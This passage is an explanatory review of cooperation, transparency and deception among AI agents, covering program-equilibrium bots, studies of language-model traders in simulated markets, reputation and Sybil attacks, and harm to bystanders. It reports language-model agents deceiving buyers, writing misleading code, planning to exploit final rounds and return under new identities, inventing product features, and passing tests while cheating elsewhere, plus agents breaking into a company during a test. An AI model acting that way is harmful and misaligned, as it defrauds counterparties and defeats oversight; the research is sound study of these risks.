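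Such programs can cooperate but do not always. If the haulier submits a program that always defects, the factory can do no better than defect too, so mutual defection is also a program equilibrium.

The solution is also fragile. If the two texts differ by one space or the name of a variable, two firms that both want to cooperate earn 2 each. A haulier that deals with fifty factories would need all of them to use the same text and to update it at the same moment. Researchers after Tennenholtz therefore looked for programs that respond to another program's behavior instead of its exact text.

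One approach is for a program to run the other one and see what it does. If both do this, however, each program simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. In 2019 the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this. It cooperates immediately with some small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. A chain of simulations has a 5% chance of ending at every step, so it stops after about 20 steps on average. When two such programs meet, the last simulated program cooperates, and every program above it copies that action. A program that always defects gets 6 in 5% of its encounters with Oesterheld's program and 2 in the rest, for an average of 2.2, much less than the 4 it could earn by cooperating. The two programs do not need to have any text in common.

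### Cooperation by proof

A program can also try to prove what the other will do. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study one such program, DupocBot, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Andrew Critch and colleagues introduced DupocBot in 2022, and its name is short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all proofs up to a certain length for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Because the proof system never proves anything false, no program can exploit DupocBot.

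Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the limit on the length of proofs is high enough, even though each cooperates only after proving that the other will. Let X be the statement that both copies cooperate. If a short enough proof of X exists, both copies will find it and cooperate, and X will be true. This follows from the programs' code, so the proof system can establish that if X has a proof, then X is true. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. A proof of X therefore exists, the copies find it, and each earns 4. A principal who switches to a program that defects against DupocBot earns 2.

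Duclaux and colleagues also showed that, under their rules of proof, DupocBot defects against CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so the two must take opposite actions. Since no program can exploit DupocBot, it must be the one that defects, and it earns 6 while CupodBot earns nothing. CupodBot is like a haulier that deals with anyone whose dishonesty it cannot prove, and it loses to a program that cooperates only when it can prove that the other will.

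DupocBot's search would take too long to run in practice, so Duclaux and colleagues worked out the outcomes by proving how the programs must behave. AI agents wrote most of the code for these proofs, about 159,000 lines over about two months, and proof-checking software verified every step. Although the programs are only a few lines long, the outcomes of some pairings still depend on an unsolved question about how long certain proofs must be.

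Duclaux and colleagues then let eight such programs compete in a simulated population in which the more successful ones became more common. The payoffs differed from Frank's but still formed a prisoner's dilemma. When programs could read each other perfectly, every simulated population ended in full cooperation. Assuming the opposite answer to the unsolved question, 95.9% did. With ten programs, the figure was 97.5%. These results depend on which programs take part. In every fully cooperative equilibrium among the eight, each side used DupocBot at least one-ninth of the time, and no other program was necessary to all of these equilibria.

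### How well language models read and write strategies

Language models may be able to predict another agent's behavior from its code without formal proofs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time, and 84.2% when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with random strings. Mistral Small was right 40.2% of the time when it answered immediately and 79.7% when it reasoned step by step. Models did worse on strategies that used chance.

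The accuracy needed to protect honest agents is lower than this. Suppose agents read each other's code, honest ones cooperate only with agents they judge to be honest, and 88% of these judgements are right for both types. In a population of honest agents, who sometimes misjudge one another, each earns 3.76 on average. A lone cheat among them earns 2.48. Honest agents earn more than the cheat as long as more than two thirds of the judgements are right.

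However, the test was easier than the real task would be. The strategies came from a public library that the models may have seen in training, and they were not written to fool a reader. A cheat would choose whichever program fooled readers most often, and accuracy on that program could be far below the average. Newer models are probably better at reading code, but probably also better at writing misleading code.

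Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had pairs of agents running the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, the programs played a game of ten rounds. Before writing its next program, each agent could read the opponent's last one. Some agents had instructions to earn as much as possible, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped.

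The agents' programs examined the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less after that, but the agents kept reacting to that code. From the second stage on, another language model judged only 9.9% of the new programs to be unrelated to the opponent's previous program. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled on variants of copying the opponent's last move. The agents used visible code mainly as information for writing their next programs, and the programs rarely made the kind of conditional commitment that Tennenholtz had in mind.

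The deceptive agents tried to exploit others most often, and only they regularly wrote code whose main purpose seemed to be to mislead the opponent. They did not earn much more than their opponents, and they and the plain profit-seekers exploited cooperative agents only moderately. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average earnings to simulate competition over many generations, a wholly cooperative population and a wholly deceptive one were both stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In another game, where two players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's coins, the plain profit-seekers took over from every starting mixture.

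So visible code did not guarantee cooperation. How much it helped where cooperation did last is also unclear, because each game ran for ten rounds and players could reward or punish earlier moves without reading any code. In an earlier experiment that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite, transparent agents trained by trial and error did not learn to cooperate.

### Why a prompt reveals less than a short program

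If the factory's agent consists of 20 lines of code, a careful reader can work out what it will do in every case. A language-model agent's written instructions, or prompt, do not determine its behaviour in this way. Two models can act differently on the same instruction, and no prompt covers every case. For example, an instruction to treat hauliers fairly does not specify whether a late lorry justifies withholding payment, so the outcome depends on the model.

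The rest of the description is in the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Together with the prompt, the weights determine how likely the model is to give each possible reply. Nobody can trace them the way they can trace a short program, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner contrast these opaque policies with code that people can inspect, test and sometimes formally verify. A haulier with the weights could run the model on thousands of imagined deals and learn a lot about its habits, but couldn't prove what it would do in the next one.

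Tennenholtz's program can check whether another program is identical to itself without having to understand it. An agent could likewise check whether another agent's weights and prompt were identical to its own, but two firms' prompts will rarely match, since each contains that firm's prices and needs. Even if they did match, the agents would also need a rule to cooperate with copies, which a short program would always follow but a language model might not.

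Duclaux and colleagues point out another weakness of testing an agent through conversation. A haulier who sees how an agent answers test questions learns nothing about how it would answer other questions, so a principal can have the agent pass the tests and cheat in situations they don't cover. Tests discourage cheating only if the agent can't tell a test from a real deal.

Principals may also have good reasons to keep instructions secret. The factory's prompt probably contains the highest price it will pay, and a haulier who reads it will ask for that price. In an example from DiGiovanni and Clifton, a country with a strong army could avoid a war by letting inspectors from a hostile neighbour see its strength, but the inspectors would also find its weak point, which the neighbour could then attack. The country may therefore refuse inspection, although it would look stronger if it could prove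 its strength alone. The full-disclosure result fails here because the evidence that proves a good type also reveals something else.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a program that discloses private information only to a counterparty whose own program is committed to using it in an agreed way. The factory could then reveal its price limit to a haulier's agent that was bound to propose a fair split. They wrote that the systems of the time could not achieve this kind of transparency, and offered their results as an upper limit on what ideal agents could achieve.

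### Showing one instruction and running another

Reading an agent's instructions perfectly is useless if the agent is following different ones. The factory might publish a prompt that promises to pay on time and give its agent a different one. It might use the published prompt with a model that it has trained further, or send the agent a private message halfway through the negotiation. It could also leave the agent unchanged and have its accounts department dispute the invoices, because the program the haulier read does not control the payment.

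Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each principal can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side and takes any action the principal likes, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game without programs, as long as principals don't choose their programs at random. This is because the other side's program can respond only to what it sees, which no longer depends on what the principal does. In the prisoner's dilemma, each firm earns 2, as it does with secret instructions.

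They also studied partial transparency. Each program received a set of probabilities about which program it was facing, and cooperated if the other was likely enough to be one it would cooperate with. More transparency generally led to more cooperation, with some exceptions when transparency was low. But DupocBot was no longer safe, because it could cooperate with a program that defected against it.

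Suppose a factory can publish fair instructions but secretly give its agent different ones. Hauliers' agents detect such a swap with probability *p* before they deal with the factory, and they cooperate if they detect nothing. A factory that swaps earns 6 if it goes unnoticed and 2 if it is caught, an average of 6 − 4*p*. An honest factory earns 4, so swapping is more profitable unless hauliers catch at least half of the swaps. Certificates that tie an agent to a particular model and prompt can raise *p*. The deposit described earlier, which a firm forfeits if it cheats, works even when *p* is zero, because its holder only has to check whether the factory paid, not what its agent's instructions said.

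## Simulated markets run by language-model agents

Deposits and certificates work in theory because the traders in economic models respond to incentives as economists expect, but language-model agents may not. In 2026, several groups of researchers had such agents trade with one another in simulated markets. Some agents cheated because their instructions required it, and others because it was profitable.

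### One seller with many names

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates a used-car market called the Lemon Market. Twelve sellers and twelve buyers, all language-model agents, trade over 50 rounds. A car is in poor, fair, good or mint condition, and only its seller knows which. In each round, a buyer sees up to five randomly chosen listings, each with a description, a price and the seller's reputation, and either bids on one car or passes. A poor car is worth $5,000 to a buyer, so a buyer who pays $30,000 for one that the seller described as good loses $25,000.

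Buyers discover a car's condition after the purchase and vote on whether the description was accurate. A seller's reputation is the share of its last ten votes that were favourable. Depending on the experiment, a single deceiver controls zero, three, six or nine of the twelve sellers. It sells only poor cars, describes them as better than they are, and varies its writing style so that its sellers do not sound alike. When a seller's reputation falls below 0.3, the deceiver drops that identity and opens a new one, which starts at 0.8. Computer scientists call this use of many false identities by one party a Sybil attack.

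Karten and colleagues ran all the sellers on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and tried three models as buyers: Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4. With three false sellers, the deceiver took less than 5% of the market's revenue. With nine, it took between 10% and 17%, depending on the buyers' model. Buyers' bids also fell from about ten a round to about six. Karten and colleagues ran each setting only three times.

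Cheating did not bring in more revenue than honest selling. With nine false sellers, the three honest ones shared 83% to 90% of revenue, or nearly 30% each, while the deceiver's nine identities together took in less than one honest seller. But Karten and colleagues report the deceiver's revenue, not its profit, and a seller who gets $30,000 for a poor car has presumably spent much less on it than an honest seller who gets the same price for a good one.

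Reputation scores clearly separated the two types of seller. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect scores, while the deceiver's identities fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 on average. Buyers did not use this difference consistently. When half the sellers were deceptive, buyers running Gemini lost a lot of money on average. They could have avoided any loss by never buying, and the buyers in Akerlof's model would have stopped buying.

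Karten and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a more cautious prompt that listed the usual price range for each condition, warned that some sellers misdescribe their cars, and suggested weighing the description against the seller's reputation and the buyer's own past purchases. With six false sellers, this prompt cut the deceiver's share of revenue by about 30% and brought buyers close to breaking even, while the number of bids stayed about the same.

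The second was to train a buyer by trial and error, using Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open-weight model. The trained buyer traded alongside eleven ordinary ones, and the number of false sellers rose from three to about seven as the trained buyer improved. After training, it detected 92% of deceptive listings, up from 88%, and bought from false sellers 11% of the time. The small gain suggests the model could already recognise most fakes. Its rate of honest purchases stayed between 17% and 33% during training, which is low partly because a buyer can take only one car a round.

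### Falling demand without withdrawal

Honest sellers could not leave this market. Buyers could decline to buy, but Karten and colleagues describe no such choice for sellers and no alternative that would make leaving worthwhile. In another of their simulated markets, firms that run out of money close down, but the car market has no such rule. The experiment can therefore show buyers losing confidence, but not the market unraveling as honest sellers leave.

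The number of honest sellers fell from twelve to three only because the researchers replaced nine of them with false ones. This may explain part of the drop in bids. If each seller lists one car, a buyer who sees five of the twelve listings will see no honest one about 16% of the time when nine sellers are false. If buyers otherwise bid as often as before, this alone would lower the number of bids from ten a round to about 8.4. The rest of the drop could come from buyers being more cautious or having fewer honest cars to compare.

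The remaining honest sellers also probably would not have wanted to leave. With three false sellers, nine honest ones shared nearly all of about ten bids a round, or roughly one each. With nine false sellers, three honest ones shared perhaps five of the six bids, or nearly two each. In the two-stage unraveling that follows from Frank's payoffs, honest traders leave because they meet too many cheats, but an honest car seller here loses only a sale by meeting a suspicious buyer. A market in which false sellers joined the honest ones instead of replacing them would be a better test.

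### Experts whose clients cannot judge the work

Someone who buys a bad car learns that it is bad, but a patient or car owner may never learn whether an expensive treatment or repair was necessary. Economists call such services credence goods. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 agents buy and sell credence goods in a game that economists had already used with people.

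Four experts compete for four clients. Each client has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and only the expert can tell which. The small treatment costs the expert $2 and solves only small problems, while the big one costs $6 and solves both. A client whose problem is solved gains $10, and a client who chooses no expert gets $1.60. Experts post a price for each treatment before clients choose an expert. They can cheat by under-treating (giving the small treatment for a big problem), by over-treating (giving the big treatment for a small problem), or by overcharging (giving the small treatment at the big one's price).

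A selfish expert always gives the small treatment and charges the higher price. Clients who expect this know they have an even chance of gaining $10, so they come only if the price is $3.40 or less. Prices are whole numbers, so every expert charges $3, earning the expert $1 and the client $2 on average. Together the eight agents earn $12 a round, half of the $24 that honest treatment would produce. The market can therefore survive with selfish experts, but the service will be cheap and poor.

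Erlei and Meub varied the experts' instructions. Some experts were told only to maximise their own payoff, some to care only about fairness between themselves and the client, some to maximise the total payoff of both, and some were given no objective. All four experts in a market had the same instructions, so no client ever had to choose between an honest expert and a dishonest one. Erlei and Meub do not report telling clients which objective the experts had, and clients saw only prices and, in longer games, their own past results.

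In single-round games, experts who cared about their own payoff and those with no objective planned to under-treat and overcharge every time. The fair-minded and efficiency-minded experts almost never cheated clients, apart from some over-treatment by the fair-minded ones. Clients still avoided every type except the efficiency-minded experts, who charged about $2 and $6 and so made no profit.

The fair-minded experts lost the most from this. They charged about $4 and $8 on average, so an honest deal would have earned the expert $2 and the client an average of $4. Instead the client stayed away and got $1.60, and the expert got nothing. A client who expected to be cheated at those prices would have expected to lose $3, so staying away made sense for clients who could not tell which kind of expert was selling. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to Akerlof's result, since honest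 sellers with a worthwhile offer sold nothing. However, the clients withdrew rather than the sellers, and they may simply have been reacting to high prices.

In another version, experts had to charge the price of the treatment they gave. In theory, an expert can then show good faith by setting the same profit margin on both treatments, because the expert would gain nothing by cheating. Self-interested experts did this, charging $5 and $9 on average, but cheating was still widespread, and clients stayed away. Experts with no objective charged $4 and $7, which made under-treatment more profitable. Clients came to them, and the experts under-treated them. When experts were legally bound to solve the problem, all clients came.

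### What clients did with a record of past treatment

Erlei and Meub also ran markets that lasted 16 rounds, with 15 markets for each combination of conditions. In half of them, clients could recognise each expert from round to round and remember how the expert had treated them. In the other half, the experts' labels changed every round. The table gives the average income per round, in dollars, that Erlei and Meub report for the version in which experts could both overcharge and choose the wrong treatment.

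| Experts' objective | Expert, not recognisable | Expert, recognisable | Client, expert not recognisable | Client, expert recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 2.04 | 2.17 | 1.61 | 2.87 |
| Own payoff | 1.31 | 1.57 | 2.50 | 0.87 |
| Fairness | −0.01 | 0.93 | 5.55 | 4.42 |
| Total payoff | −0.82 | −1.06 | 6.23 | 6.42 |

The experts who cheated earned more than those who did not, with or without recognition. The efficiency-minded experts lost money round after round, although they could have broken even by charging too much to attract any customers. They followed their assigned role, but a firm whose agent lost a dollar a round would replace it.

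Recognition helped the fair-minded experts. Clients paid these experts $5.32 on average when they could identify them and $4.37 when they could not, which turned the experts' loss of one cent into a profit of 93 cents. Self-interested experts gained only 26 cents, a change that Erlei and Meub could not distinguish from zero. The profit gap between the two types fell by about half.

The effect on clients is harder to interpret. Clients of self-interested experts earned $2.50 a round when experts were not recognisable and $0.87 when they were, but most of this difference seems to come from the mix of problems. These experts under-treated every client with a big problem in both versions, so only clients with small problems benefited from treatment. At the prices they paid, clients could have averaged $2.50 only if about 69% of those who saw an expert had small problems, although the design called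 for 50%. The same calculation gives 48% for the markets with recognisable experts. Clients of experts with no stated objective earned more when experts were recognisable, but they also had more small problems.

Client agents clearly did not punish dishonesty. A client whose problem remained unsolved could work out that the expert had under-treated it, yet clients kept returning to such experts as long as prices were low. Clients who could recognise self-interested experts earned about half of what they would have earned by staying away for all 16 rounds. In an earlier experiment with people, which Erlei and Meub use for comparison, recognition lowered under-treatment from 73% to 64% and overcharging from 79% to 62%. The self-interested GPT-5.1 experts always under-treated, with or without recognition.

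The clients had little to gain from punishing one expert because the other three had the same instructions and cheated too. The only effective punishment was to leave the market and take $1.60 instead. Making one of the four experts honest would have tested whether clients could learn to prefer that expert.

Judging by the prices, such an expert might have struggled. Without recognition, clients paid self-interested experts $3.95 on average, less than they paid fair-minded ones. A cheat can charge less because the small treatment costs $2 whatever the client needs. Clients who choose by price would then go to the cheat, and the honest expert would lose business despite offering the better deal. These prices come from separate markets, and experts might set different ones if they competed directly. Erlei and Meub also cite an earlier experiment in which people who cared about their clients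 handed their decisions to a language model and won business from selfish rivals because clients could read the model's objective.

### How a new identity weakens a reputation

The deceiver in the Lemon Market kept cheating because a bad record did it so little harm. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) analyses when reputation can control an agent that can start again under a new name. It treats reputation as capital, because a better record brings in more business. A good record gives an agent more to lose by cheating, but customers also trust it with more money, so it can steal more.

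Suppose an established agent earns 4 a week by dealing honestly, and can take 10 in one week by cheating everyone at once. It then has to start again at 2 a week until it has rebuilt its reputation. Cheating gains it 6 in the first week and costs it 2 in each week of rebuilding, so cheating pays if rebuilding takes two weeks but not if it takes four. Gatta and colleagues also consider a stake that the agent forfeits if it misbehaves. A stake makes cheating less attractive, but it also makes honest business more expensive and so can reduce an honest agent's effort.

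In the Lemon Market, a new identity starts with a score of 0.8, close to an honest seller's near-perfect score, so a seller can rebuild its reputation almost immediately. A buyer could avoid most new dishonest sellers by dealing only with sellers above 0.9, but this would also exclude every honest newcomer. When identities are easy to replace, buyers can protect themselves only by putting all newcomers at a disadvantage, including honest ones.

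Agents already have public ratings on blockchains. In August 2025, developers proposed ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents and their ratings on the Ethereum blockchain. Anyone can create a new identity there at little cost. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that 81% of properly registered Ethereum agents that offered a service had received ratings that looked like the product of a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. For agents that also had other ratings, removing the suspicious ratings lowered the median score by 15.9 points. The agents that customers were most likely to hire had the most inflated ratings. This doesn't show that they served customers badly, since an honest agent may also buy ratings if its rivals do.

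Payment records are harder to fake than reviews because each payment costs money. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested ratings based on 66 million payments by AI agents over 157 days, which totalled $6.1 million, or about nine cents each. A provider's rating varies by buyer because the system follows payments outward from the providers that buyer already trusts. False customers that pay only one another therefore don't improve anyone's rating. In simulated attacks on the ratings seen by 813 buyers, manipulation cost the equivalent of 20% of everything those buyers had spent. It was about 23 times harder than under the usual method, which relies on the choices of buyers with similar histories.

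Payments show that a provider had customers, but not that it treated them well. Clients in Erlei and Meub's markets kept paying experts who cheated them, so ratings based on those payments would have made the cheats look trustworthy.

### Sellers that plan their exit

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), sellers decided for themselves whether to cheat. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A high-quality product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, and a low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3. A seller who passed off a low-quality product as a high-quality one made $6, compared with $4 from an honest high-quality sale, and the buyer lost $4. Ratings were public, but they had no effect on sales because buyers had so much money that they bought every product on offer. A seller who cared only about profit would therefore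 have cheated every time.

The sellers cheated much less than that. On average, about 46 of 357 sales were deceptive, or 13%, though the number varied widely over the five runs. But Lei and colleagues also questioned sellers about their plans before they acted, and found that every seller intended to exploit the final rounds, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it. They also found that 63% showed an intention to discard a bad record by returning under a new identity.

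Lei and colleagues calculate that buyers who understood the sellers' incentives would refuse everything advertised as high quality, so only low-quality products would sell. The buyers in their experiment bought everything, so this did not happen. In Agent Bazaar, buyers became cautious, but sellers could not respond by leaving. Unraveling needs both buyers who stop buying and sellers who can react, and neither experiment had both.

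Lei and colleagues then let sellers back a claim with money, like the deposit discussed earlier. A seller who backed a claim of high quality put up $8, and a buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and receive the $8 if it was false. If buyers challenge false claims with probability *p*, lying earns 6 − 8*p* dollars, which is less than the $4 from selling honestly when *p* is above one quarter. Deceptive sales fell to 14 out of about 462, and both sellers and buyers earned more. But when they added messages that put sellers under pressure from a price war, the number of deceptive sales was similar with the guarantee (8.0) and without it (9.8).

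Challenges work only if the buyer can check the product afterwards. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a shopping site that can't check sellers' claims and sees only customers' complaints, some of them mistaken, in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*. The sellers are language models that write their own listings. Even when told to be honest, they invented product features in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on the model, when they competed for sales.

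The site's remedy is to lower a seller's rating, but only when complaints exceed about 7.5%, the level that honest sellers might reach through mistaken complaints. The penalty is 4.6 times harsher for a seller with a perfect rating than for one with the lowest. Yang and colleagues assume that customers check trusted sellers less carefully and so complain less often about their lies. If each penalty were equally harsh, trusted sellers would lose less by lying.

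The penalty protected buyers by cutting the sales of badly rated liars. It changed what the sellers wrote only when Yang and colleagues added a short note after each drop in a seller's rating, suggesting that the seller reconsider what might have caused the loss. Stating the rating rule in the prompt did not have the same effect. In economic models, a seller notices when its lies lose it money and stops lying. These sellers needed a reminder to make the connection. A principal has a reason to supply that reminder only if the penalty is large enough to make lying unprofitable.

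### How agents judge and choose partners

Honest agents that cannot recognise one another directly have to rely on records of past behaviour. *CoopEval* (2026), a test of ways to sustain cooperation among language models, found that such records worked much less well than repeated meetings between the same agents. Models tended to cooperate less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. A cheat would gain from replacing a bad record with a new identity, but if agents treat strangers better than proven cooperators, an honest agent would also have a reason to discard its record. Giving models more detailed information about a partner's past slightly reduced cooperation.

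*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) studied cooperation within groups, where one cheat can benefit from everybody else's effort. In its theoretical model, cooperation is stable only if agents help when all members have good reputations and stop when even one has a bad one. Current language models judged others too leniently to reliably prevent exploitation in the long run. Erlei and Meub's clients were similarly lenient, and forgiving a cheat was not the sensible choice in either setting.

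People often look for signs of character when choosing a partner, and AI agents may do the same using descriptions that take no effort to write. In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) asked agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 to pick one of six candidates for a task. The researchers told the agents that the candidates differed only in personality, and gave a short description of each with one strength and one weakness. Over 150 trials, the agents chose the conscientious candidate 103 times, the one open to new ideas 33 times and the anxious, vigilant one 14 times.

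The choosing agents never picked the agreeable candidate, either in these trials or in 225 more in which they had personalities themselves. The tasks gave partners no opportunity to cheat, so the choosers didn't need a kind partner to protect them. Still, the result suggests that describing an agent as conscientious will win it business, while describing it as warm may not.

In the second set of trials, agents chose partners like themselves less often than chance would predict. Hidden cooperators can survive if they meet one another more often than they would at random, but these agents' preferences would make such meetings less frequent than chance. But Wang and colleagues tested personality traits rather than honesty, and used only one model, so cooperative agents might still seek one another out when they risk being cheated.

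Agents can also rely on group membership. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, put agents into small societies divided into arbitrarily named groups and had them share out points for ten rounds. Each agent then divided ten points between a member of its own group and an outsider, and could keep some for itself. In one version, the member had been stingy in the past and the outsider generous. Eleven of fifteen OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider, while the four smallest favoured their own group. The more capable models gave more weight to what an individual had done, but Chen wrote these histories, and the agents could not fake them.

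In societies running GPT-4.1 mini, shared experience raised agents' favouritism towards newcomers with their own group's label by about 3.5 points out of ten, although they had never dealt with those newcomers. A cheat that acquired the label would therefore benefit before it had any record. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two of the newest models in the study, split their points almost evenly between the groups after the same kind of experience, so acquiring a label would have helped a cheat little with them.

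## When the harm falls on people outside the deal

The people who lost money in those simulated markets could have refused to trade, but bystanders have no say in the deal. Economists call a cost that a deal imposes on bystanders a negative externality. Adding numbers to the waste-disposal example shows how a market with such a cost differs from a lemons market.

### A harmful agent that everybody can recognise

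Suppose a factory can choose between two purchasing agents. The harmless one arranges proper waste disposal and earns the factory 10 a month. The harmful one finds hauliers who tip the waste into the river, which earns the factory 11 and costs the people downstream 5. Both agents cost the software company the same to run, and everybody can tell them apart.

A factory that cares only about its own earnings buys the harmful agent, and would pay up to 1 more for it than for the harmless one. The haulier is content too, and since nobody in the market fears a loss, no price falls and nobody withdraws. If 100 factories do this, they gain 100 a month in total and the residents lose 500.

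An observer could tell this market from one with hidden quality. Hidden quality leads to low prices and few sales, and good sellers pay for tests and guarantees to stand out. When bystanders bear the harm, sales are brisk, harmful agents sell at no discount or even at a premium, and self-interested buyers have no use for proof that an agent is harmless. Publishing every agent's type would revive trade in Akerlof's market, where too few cars are sold, but it would not reduce the excessive trade in harmful agents here.

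Harmless agents can still disappear. If factories compete closely, those with harmful agents can pass some of the extra 1 on to customers as lower prices, and a factory with a harmless agent may be unable to match those prices. Good types also leave a lemons market, but here the customers move to cheaper factories, so total sales grow, and this happens even though everybody knows the types.

The residents lose 5 for the factory to gain 1, so they could pay the factory 2 to use the harmless agent and both sides would be better off. The economist Ronald Coase explained in 1960 why such bargains are possible in principle and why the effort of arranging them often prevents them. Hidden types are a further obstacle, because a factory that always meant to use the harmless agent can also demand the 2. If 60 of the 100 factories would otherwise choose harmful agents, paying all 100 costs the residents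 200 and saves them 300. If only 30 would, paying all 100 still costs 200 but saves only 150.

Some bystanders cannot bargain because they don't know there is anything to bargain over. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had bought nothing when OpenAI's agents broke into it during a test in July 2026, an incident the evaluation organisation METR reported that August.

### When principals care about the harm

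Many principals care about what happens to other people. Suppose a principal counts each unit of a bystander's loss as a loss of *w* to itself. It then values the harmful agent at 11 − 5*w*, which is less than the harmless agent's value of 10 if *w* is above 0.2. A factory with a *w* of 0.3 values the harmful agent at 9.5 and would pay up to 0.5 more for the harmless one.

A concerned factory can pay extra for a harmless agent only if it can recognise one. Suppose that making an agent harmless costs the software company an extra 0.3 per customer. If buyers can see the difference, the company can charge concerned factories 0.4 more and make a profit. If they can't, the harmless agent sells at the same price as the harmful one and the company loses 0.3 on every sale. As in Akerlof's model, the company then stops making the harmless agent, even though some buyers would pay more than the extra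 cost.

Revealing types also helps buyers who don't care about the residents find harmful agents. Suppose 40 of the 100 factories have a *w* of 0.3, the other 60 care only about their earnings, and half of the agents on sale are harmful. If nobody can tell the agents apart, about 50 factories end up with a harmful one, and the residents lose 250. If everybody can tell them apart, the 60 self-interested factories all choose harmful agents, and the residents lose 300. With 70 concerned factories instead of 40, that loss would be 150. In this example, disclosure reduces the residents' losses only if more than half of the factories care enough to act on it.

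A concerned principal may also doubt that its own restraint achieves anything. In *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers*, Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi (2024) study rational consumers who care about the consequences of their purchases. When one person buys less of a harmful good, the market offsets part of the reduction, for example because the price falls slightly and other people buy more. Kaufmann and colleagues show that, as a result, even consumers who fully account for the harm to others buy too much.

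By the same reasoning, the factory's threshold is higher. After a refusal, a haulier with room for one more illegal load may offer that room to another factory at a lower price. If this happens 60% of the time, refusing the harmful agent prevents an expected loss of only 2, so the factory refuses only if its *w* is above 0.5. At 80%, it has to care about the residents as much as about itself. This effect depends on the haulier's limited capacity. If the harm requires only the software, one principal's refusal doesn't free up capacity for another to use.

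### How many people pay to avoid harming others

Laboratory markets can show how common such concern is. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do markets erode social responsibility?*, set up a market with sellers, buyers and passive participants who could not trade. Sellers could offer two versions of a product that buyers valued equally. One took money from a passive participant, and the other harmed nobody but cost more to make. Self-interested traders would trade only the cheaper version.

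Many Swiss participants chose the harmless version, and buyers paid a higher price for it. This generally persisted when Bartling, Weber and Yao increased competition among sellers and when they limited what buyers knew about the harm. The second result is encouraging for markets where types are hard to see, although the buyers still had some information. In China the harmful version was more common, even though Chinese and Swiss participants had shown similar concern for others in choices outside the market. In both countries, people showed less concern for others as consumers than in comparable individual decisions.

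The results have held up in later work. FORRT's atlas of replications, a public record of repeated studies, lists one replication, from 2019, and classes it as successful. In that replication, concern for others also hardly depended on whether the harm was concentrated or spread out. Bartling, Valero and colleagues (2022) ran similar markets in *Public Discourse and Socially Responsible Market Behavior*. The harmless version had about 50% of the Swiss market, and a smaller share in China, as before.

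A share of 50% should not be carried over directly to AI agents. In the waste example it would be the point where disclosure starts to help, but the share depends on how much the harmless version costs and how much harm it prevents. The traders in these experiments were also spending their own money, and in most of the markets their victims were other participants. A purchasing department answers to owners or shareholders and may never hear of the people harmed downstream.

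Bartling and colleagues also found that a short discussion before trading can greatly increase the share of harmless trade. Their three studies had 2,457 participants in 187 markets, and in most conditions the participants first discussed the market in an online chat for eight minutes. In the Swiss markets of the first study, almost all later trade was in the harmless version when participants talked before learning whether they would be buyers, sellers or victims. The share also rose by about 50 percentage points in China. Results were similar when people already knew their roles, or when the victims could not join the chat.

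In the second and third studies, the harm was a smaller donation to a charity that pays farmers in poor countries to plant trees. Discussion had a similar effect, even after several rounds of trading. The effect was slightly weaker when people only read what others had written, and it vanished when they could opt out, although most still took part. Bartling and colleagues found that people's expectations of one another moved much like the market shares, and they infer that discussion works partly by convincing people that others will also avoid the harm.

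Firms that deploy agents could hold such discussions, but a voluntary forum may be closer to the version that failed. Competing firms that meet to agree on how their agents will behave can also agree on prices, a complication that was absent in the laboratory.

### Delegating the dishonest part

In those markets, people chose the harmful product themselves. A principal who uses an AI agent can leave the harmful step to the agent, and *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes people less honest. Participants privately saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so honest reporting would earn about 35 cents on average and always reporting a six would earn 60. The researchers paid these earnings, so they lost money when participants cheated.

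In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine in one of three ways. Some wrote rules stating what to report for each number. Others trained the machine by picking a set of example reports that were honest, sometimes inflated or always six. The rest set a seven-position dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second study repeated this with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, and about half delegated, whichever method they were given.

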